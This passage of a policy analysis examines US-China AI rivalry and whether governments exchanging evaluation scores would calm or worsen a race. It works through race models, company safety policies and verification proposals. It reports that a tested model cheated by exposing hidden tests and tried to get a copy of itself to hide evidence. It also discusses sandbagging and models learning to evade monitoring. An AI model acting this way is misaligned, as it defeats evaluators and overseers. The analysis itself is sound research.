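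Chinese reactions are harder to see, because officials there say less in public. The state-run China Daily reported the narrowest estimate as good news in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) carried a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank estimated that China was three to twelve months behind and asked the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese editors' introduction told readers that the threats described in the report would serve to lobby the American government to suppress China.

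A published evaluation can be accurate and still look to the laggard like preparation for sanctions, especially if the department that publishes it also writes the export rules. This complicates the argument from bargaining theory that disclosure can calm a race. A Chinese company that sees an evaluation this way has more reason to stop releasing its best models openly and to do without American chips. The move away from American chips has already happened to some extent. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tried to develop its own chips, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Export controls are enough to explain that move, whatever the evaluations showed.

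### Why the sequence does not establish cause

Most of these reactions have at least one other plausible explanation. The most common is price. V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven CAISI benchmarks, and K3 was also cheap. An American company losing customers to a cheaper product will lobby against it even if the product is two years behind. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, which gave them a reason to emphasize to investors that they were ahead and to Congress that they were in danger.

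Any of several political events could also have moved policy in either direction without new test scores. The November chip rules followed a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips that ended with the resignation of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Trump was trying to preserve a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two leaders holding hands three days after the new restrictions.

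Causation may also run in the other direction. Chip controls help determine the capability gap, which people then cite as a reason to tighten or abandon the controls. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thought a 3% gap cast doubt on whether the United States could keep its supremacy, and the narrowing raised questions about whether the restrictions were useful. Seven weeks later, commentators attributed a widening gap to the same restrictions.

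The strongest evidence that a published comparison caused a reaction would be an unplanned change within hours of a surprising score. Share prices move that fast, which is why the fall in Nvidia's share price is the clearest reaction on record. Budgets, export rules and testing schedules take months to change, and by then new models and estimates have come out, so it is harder to attribute the change to any one comparison.

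### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules take their rivals into account. A published comparison could therefore change the precautions a company must take to protect the public, even if it neither calms nor alarms anyone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities in a model require which safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

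Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. DeepSeek released R1 three months later, so the idea cannot have come from that release. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, goes further by no longer committing Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

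OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's safety effort and how dangerous the rival's system is, whereas Anthropic's condition depends on the capability gap. A score that shows a close competitor therefore weakens Anthropic's commitment even if that competitor is extremely careful. Anthropic has thus adopted as policy the behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues predicted in 2013 for teams that can see each other's capabilities.

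The Kimi K3 test shows how an official evaluation might be used in applying OpenAI's clause. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber attacks, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model. That is good evidence for one half of the clause. The other half requires a high-risk system, and the test suggested that K3 was not one. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

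That could change quickly. In November, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reported that a new Moonshot model had come within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material from its training data. If evaluators confirm the result, it will interest both export-control officials in Washington and whoever decides how strict OpenAI's safeguards need to be. Any use of the clause should at least be visible, because OpenAI has committed to announcing it.

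Anthropic's condition raises the question of which competitor counts. Tom's Hardware notes that nearly every leading Western lab ranks between the best American model and the best Chinese one. Anthropic might therefore lead China by eight months but its nearest American rival by only a few weeks. If the closest competitor is the one that counts, news about China would rarely matter, and governments exchanging scores would do little to restore the promise to pause.

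The rules also leave room for self-serving judgments, because each company decides whether its own lead is significant and earns more if it concludes that the lead is not significant. But a company far enough behind might have broken the earlier unconditional promise. Writing down the condition makes a company's behaviour easier to predict, including for its rivals.

### One lead, opposite conclusions

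In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies could not slow by more than their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. He therefore wanted that lead to be as large as possible.

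Amodei's limit is close to the leader's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is at its maximum, which is to use its whole lead for precautions. The limit also makes the published estimates of the lead important. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept to the previous American pace, an eight-month lead, CAISI's estimate in May, would last sixteen months. A four-month lead, Epoch's estimate for open models in the same month, would last eight.

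The United States may be able to slow down for longer than these figures for its lead suggest. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, a slowdown at the American frontier would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, so they would slow down too. Several leading Chinese labs deny that they depend on distilling American models. The committee used its finding to argue for punishing the copying, and Amodei's argument for a larger lead also supports punishing it.

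Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. None of the people she asked in Washington had a clear answer. She points out that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. She thinks anxiety about China comes from mistaking its ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and single examples for the whole industry. Unless that anxiety is addressed, she argues, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

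The record since 2025 partly supports her. Lutnick treated a wide gap as a reason to keep leading, and the House committee treated near-parity as a reason to build more. But her question does not quite refute Amodei, because he described a limit on how far to slow, which requires no minimum lead. Even a four-month lead would allow a developer to spend an extra month testing a model. Her objection is stronger against his wish to enlarge the lead first, since that gives a government no date on which to stop enlarging the lead and start using it.

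The Trump administration sees the American lead in AI as protection. Bessent said on 20 November that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, any slowdown weakens the country's defences. Trump went further at the Shenzhen summit, where he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same week, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and did not make the pause conditional on China's position.

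Amodei and Bessent largely agree on the size of the gap, but they disagree about what the lead is for and whether the greater danger is a Chinese system or an American one that its makers cannot control. A more accurate measurement would settle neither disagreement, though it could matter to people who accept Amodei's reasoning and want to know how many months they have.

### The US-China dialogue

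Officials in Washington have also cited the US lead in AI to explain why they are talking to Beijing. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think the United States would be discussing AI with China if China were ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he described a plan to write American practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. A Chinese negotiator might read Bessent's remarks as a reason to catch up before signing an agreement.

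The talks became more formal in September. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) also gives November as the deadline for the next exchange.

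It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue and were setting up the channel for quickly warning each other of a serious AI incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted him on what the two sides expected to exchange, which suggests that they had not yet exchanged it. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards announced an agreement on human control of military AI, but it did not appear in any written statement. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

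Bessent's list of topics includes methods of testing models before their release, but it does not commit either government to sharing scores. Methods are easier to share because they reveal nothing about who is ahead, and a warning about an incident reveals a failure of control without giving a ranking. Each side could agree to share both without the risks that arise in race models when capabilities are visible. Better safety methods could still tempt rivals to deploy sooner, as Stafford and colleagues warn.

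An exchange of scores for released models would also be lopsided. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers without needing permission. It has also tested the strongest American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which requires the companies' help. Beijing can't do the same with American models whose weights are secret. Washington would therefore learn little from Chinese scores for models it can already test, and would want results for unreleased Chinese models.

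## What exchanged evaluation results would tell leader and laggard

If the United States and China exchanged test results as well as test methods, officials on each side would have to judge the other's strength from a few numbers. In 2026, testers gave the same AI system very different scores depending on details of the test that an official reading the scores might never learn.

### One system, several scores

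METR measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, Sol's submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests METR used to mark them. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

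METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gives 71 hours, but so few long tasks remain that the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading systems.

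A rival government might care most about the highest figure, which counts cheating as success. A system that cheats on a test has failed the task, but it has shown a skill that intelligence services value. If two states exchanged time horizons without agreeing how to count cheating, they could honestly report figures that differed by a factor of more than 20 for equally capable systems.

A system's score can also depend on its *harness*, the software that shows it a task, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, an organisation that publishes tests of machine reasoning, uses a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, whose rules players must work out for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness is the same for every company's systems and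 keeps only the notes that a system chooses to write down. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve Astra's reasoning between moves and summarise long sessions.

With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on its low reasoning setting and 62.7% on its highest. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% on every reasoning setting.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. The standard harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time.

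Comparisons can mislead when the harnesses differ. After Astra's launch, news coverage widely compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW made this mistake too, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness for both, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, so the mismatch added 37 points to the gap.

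A government that tests a rival's systems could make a subtler version of this mistake. An American institute that downloads a Chinese model may not know which set-up works best, so its tests might understate the model's capabilities and overstate the American lead. This could be one of several reasons why CAISI found a wider gap for DeepSeek's V4 Pro than DeepSeek's own results implied.

### Why a low score proves little

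Even if the tests are perfect, stronger systems that developers keep in-house can change which state leads and by how much. Suppose the scores of 70 and 64 in the imagined exchange came from released systems, and each state might have a hidden one that would score up to ten points higher. The leader's best system would then score between 70 and 80, and the laggard's between 64 and 74, so the supposed leader could be anywhere from 16 points ahead to 4 points behind.

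Submitting an old system is the simplest way for a state to look weak. The state could also choose a low reasoning setting, supply a poor harness, or train the system to fail certain tasks. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ruling out sandbagging as an unsolved research problem, and warns that models, as well as developers, might sandbag.

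Exaggerating a system's ability is harder, because a system can't solve problems beyond its ability. But a developer could train its system on leaked test questions, have people secretly help it, or pass the questions to somebody else's better system. An examiner can largely prevent this by writing new tasks and running them on computers it controls. The examiner must also check how the system reached its answers, because cheating like Sol's could inflate the score even if the developer is honest.

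A test therefore gives a minimum estimate. If a state scores 70 under proper supervision, its rival can be confident that the state has a system at least that good, but not that it has nothing better. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds a mathematical model of testing on this idea, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability.

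Exchanged results are more credible when they are alarming than when they are reassuring. In the imagined exchange, the stronger state's score of 70 does not rule out the weaker state's fear that its rival is near 90, because the stronger state could have withheld its best system. The stronger state, which had assumed that its rival was near 40, learns for certain that the rival can score 64 and that the race is closer than it thought. The weaker state gets only some evidence that it is not hopelessly behind.

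An evaluator with access to a developer's internal work could make low scores more believable. METR says a pre-release test cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems. The same access would help show whether the developer had a better model, but a rival state would have to trust the evaluator or send its own, which creates the security risks of inspections.

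### How leader and laggard would respond

The four combinations of who learns and what they learn lead to different responses, each with its own conditions:

| | The gap is small | The gap is large |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Cuts safety to stay ahead if the race is decisive. Slows down if it can see that the laggard will slow down too. | Takes more care if it does not fear a preventive attack. Otherwise it may hurry or hide its work. |
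| **Laggard** | Cuts safety to overtake if enmity and decisiveness are high. Joins a slowdown if it can see that the leader has slowed. | Gives up or seeks a deal if enmity is low. Gambles, or considers a preventive attack, if it expects the leader to dominate it. |

The models differ most when the leader's lead is small. In the one-move model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead leaves little room for caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits for the laggard gives up its whole lead, so it loses less by holding back when that lead is small.

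Their formulas give the largest lead a firm will give up. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.7, the leader waits only if its lead is below about 0.1, the progress it makes at full speed in a tenth of a unit of time. At a hazard of 0.9 it waits with a lead of up to about 0.3, and above 1 it waits whatever its lead. These figures assume the laggard also slows down once it catches up. A leader that had agreed to wait could therefore change its mind if it learned that its lead was much larger than it thought, although the same discovery would make it more careful in the one-move model.

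A leader with a large lead also has to consider how the laggard will react to the results. If the leader expects sabotage, it may use its extra time to guard data centres, or try to finish sooner. The race models leave out attacks, so their prediction that a large lead increases safety is most plausible when the laggard has no realistic way to stop the leader by force.

A laggard that hates its rival is most likely to gamble when it is close behind, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. But if a small lead hardly affects who wins, the laggard can compete without gambling.

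A laggard that is far behind has the least to gain from taking risks, but it may also be the most afraid of losing. It can accept second place more easily when enmity is low. The two states can also make a deal, but Stafford and Trager find that if the rewards for winning are high, the leader will not offer enough when the gap is too large. A laggard that expects domination and gets no adequate offer has reasons to attack if an attack could work.

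All four responses depend on what each side believed beforehand. Proof of a small gap shocks a leader that thought it was far ahead, but changes little for one that already knew its rival was close.

### One exchange in numbers

Suppose two states race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 1. Each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the stronger state always wins. A state that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. If the states exchange exact scores, the winner's safety level equals the gap *d* between their capabilities, up to a maximum of 1.

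The effect of the exchange depends on whether each state's capability is above or below 1. Each integral below multiplies the winner's risk by how likely each value of *x* or *d* is in that case and adds up the results.

| Capabilities | Chance | Risk of disaster without an exchange | Risk after an exact exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 1 | 25% | ∫₁² (1 − *x*/2) · 2(*x* − 1) d*x* = 1/6 | ∫₀¹ (1 − *d*) · 2(1 − *d*) d*d* = 2/3 |
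| Both below 1 | 25% | ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*/2) · 2*x* d*x* = 2/3 | ∫₀¹ (1 − *d*) · 2(1 − *d*) d*d* = 2/3 |
| One above, one below | 50% | ∫₁² (1 − *x*/2) d*x* = 1/4 | ∫₀¹ (1 − *d*) · *d* d*d* = 1/6 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 5/12 |

If both states are strong, the exchange raises the risk from 17% to 67%. Without it, the winner has an average capability of 1.67 and takes 83% of full precautions, because it thinks its rival is probably weaker. The exchange reveals that the average gap is only a third, so the winner can take only a third of full precautions.

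If both states are weak, the risk is 67% whether or not they exchange results. Two weak states are already reckless, and some learn that they have room to be more careful while others learn that they don't. If one state is strong and the other weak, exchanging results lowers the risk from 25% to 17%, because the stronger state usually discovers that it has a comfortable lead.

The average risk rises from 33% to 42%. The exchange between two strong states adds 12.5 percentage points, and the exchange between unequal states subtracts about 4.

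This calculation assumes that a strong state does not know whether its rival is strong, which poorly describes Washington and Beijing. Suppose both states already know that both capabilities are above 1, but not the exact figures. Capability up to 1 then gives neither side an advantage, so each state bases its safety on what it has beyond that, and chooses (*x* − 1)/2. The average risk is already 67% before they exchange anything, because each knows its rival is strong, and exchanging exact scores does not change that average. For governments that already read published comparisons, an exchange may therefore add less risk than the rise from 33% to 42% suggests.

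The result also depends on decisiveness, because the model assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that exchanging capabilities can make the race safer on average when decisiveness is lower. In their main comparison, the averages with and without the exchange are equal when luck plays no part. In the example here, the exchange starts 8 points worse, so decisiveness might have to fall below their turning point of about 6 before the exchange became safer, if it did at all.

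### Choosing what to exchange

States do not have to exchange exact scores. They could report less, report later, or report on something other than capability:

| What the states exchange | What it reveals about the gap | What it does for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | As much as the tests can measure | Corrects wild guesses, but a low score is hard to believe |
| Bands of scores | Large gaps, but not small ones | Keeps a narrow lead hidden, but tells a weaker state that it is behind |
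| Whether a system has passed a danger threshold | Very little until one state passes it | Warns of danger, but may alarm the state that is behind |
| Scores released after a delay | Where the gap stood months ago | Shows a trend, but cannot rule out a recent jump |
| Results of safeguard tests only | Little directly | Shows whether a rival is taking care, if it cannot rig the tests |
| Reports that development has stopped | Who is ahead stays hidden | Supports a mutual pause directly |

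Hiding detail does not always make an exchange safer. Suppose the two states in the worked example report only whether they are above or below 1, the simplest system of bands. If both are above, the risk is 67%, the same as with exact scores. If both are below, it is also 67%.

If the two states are on opposite sides, the model's equilibrium risk is about 33%, compared with 25% without an exchange and 17% with exact scores. The weaker state now knows it is weaker and never chooses a safety level above about 0.13. The stronger state faces a reckless rival but cannot tell whether its lead is large enough to take full precautions. The average risk is about 50%, higher than under either secrecy or exact scores.

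A yes-or-no danger threshold divides capability into two bands, with the line set high. If the line is at 1.8, both states will answer no 81% of the time. When they do, their behaviour does not change, because a state that knows only its own capability chooses the same safety level however high the rival's range extends. If one answers yes and the other no, the risk rises from 5% to about 42%, because the laggard becomes reckless and the leader can no longer be careful. The average risk over all cases is about 41%, almost the same as with exact scores. The threshold therefore concentrates the danger in the rare moment when one state passes it. Governments could prepare by agreeing in advance to pause when either state answers yes.

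Shevlane and colleagues suggested a high threshold of this kind for AI companies in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They worried that a developer who saw a competitor's results might rush its own release or skimp on safety to catch up. They proposed that companies promptly tell each other about unexpected or important *alignment* problems, meaning signs that a system isn't behaving as its makers intend. Companies would also report when a system passed certain high danger thresholds, but would wait until deployment to share more.

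Waiting until deployment to exchange results protects a developer's plans, but it also delays detection. A state could build a hidden lead while its rival studied the scores of an older system.

In the race model, reports about safeguards can reveal which state is ahead, even though in principle they avoid ranking the two. If stronger states take more care, a state that reports a safety level of 0.9 reveals that its capability is 1.8. Real developers differ too much in attitude for anyone to calculate this exactly, but a detailed report on safeguards against a particular danger implies that the system could cause it.

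Good results can also be misleading. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected Sol's misbehaviour and shared information about incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Shevlane and colleagues warn that developers could train systems to pass known safety tests, as Volkswagen built cars that passed emissions tests but polluted on the road. They suggest that examiners keep some tests private.

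If states exchange safety methods along with the results, the benefit depends on how hostile they are. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology is more likely to reduce overall risk between bitter rivals, because they are more willing to deploy a dangerous version already and an improvement leads them to take fewer new risks. Moderately hostile states may respond to a small improvement by deploying a system they would otherwise have held back.

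A report that development has stopped, or has kept to an agreed speed, comes closest to what Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to know to slow down. To make such a report, an evaluator would have to monitor the developer's computing use and internal research, because an evaluation score cannot show that nobody is training a better system elsewhere.

### Proposals for exchanges between rivals

Several governments already test AI systems together, though the United States and China do not do so with each other. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise involving the European Commission and government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but not the United States or China. For the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes used two systems as *agents*, which carry out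 tasks by themselves, and two others as judges. They ran these tests in nine languages and compared the judges' marks with those of people. The aim was to learn how to test agents more than to measure the capabilities of particular models.

Washington and Beijing could copy this exercise without learning who was ahead, but they would have to change who does the work. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every joint exercise, and participants came mostly from high-income countries. Neither rival would accept the other as sole leader. Language could also cause disputes. The automated judges in the exercise on agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and if such judges were less reliable in Chinese than in English, Beijing could reasonably reject their scores.

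*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way to test secret systems without sending human inspectors, who might steal what they see. The rivals would jointly design an AI "evaluations bot" and run it in a data centre that both trust. It would carry out *zero-knowledge* tests, which confirm a result without exposing anything else about the system. The joint design would let each state check that the bot had no hidden way of leaking secrets.

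Under this proposal, inspectors would need enough access to be sure they are testing the right model, which creates security risks. The bot would also have to be good at drawing out a system's abilities, and the knowledge and test questions it needed could help either state improve its own systems. Even a perfectly secure bot could not find a system that a state never submitted.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) briefly suggests a START for AI, modeled on the treaties under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and monitored each other intensively despite deep distrust. Custom hardware and software would protect secrets, and third parties would conduct audits. One of the four institutions the paper examines, a joint project between the United States and its allies, could host such monitoring. The paper predicts that the project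 would continue the chip restrictions that keep China from the frontier, and describes an invitation to adversaries as unlikely. Beijing would have little reason to open its laboratories on those terms unless the monitoring also covered American systems and China received something in return.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more gradual plan. The United States and China, perhaps with other countries, would begin by monitoring AI developments and sharing relevant information. They would make limited public disclosures about emerging risks, set up secure channels between senior officials, and fund prototype verification methods before an agreement took effect. This would let them discover disagreements about what the tests mean before any country had to rely on the results. But disclosures about the growing dangers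 of AI could also draw attention to how powerful it is.

Information other than exact scores can also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation on safety could advance the most capable systems everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile participant a chance to do harm. Sharing only a result exposes less than sharing the questions and techniques that produced it, but Shevlane and colleagues note that a result can also be hazardous if it reveals that a new kind of attack is possible. The Singapore Consensus still lists some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, which suggests that the benefits of some tests outweigh these risks, though it is harder to agree on which ones.

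An independent organisation could run the tests and tell each government only what both had agreed to share, but it would need more freedom than METR had when it examined Sol. OpenAI supplied confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement, and its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If each government could block reports to the other in the same way, a missing report could mean that a state had passed a danger threshold, that it was protecting an ordinary secret, or that its lawyers were still reviewing the report.
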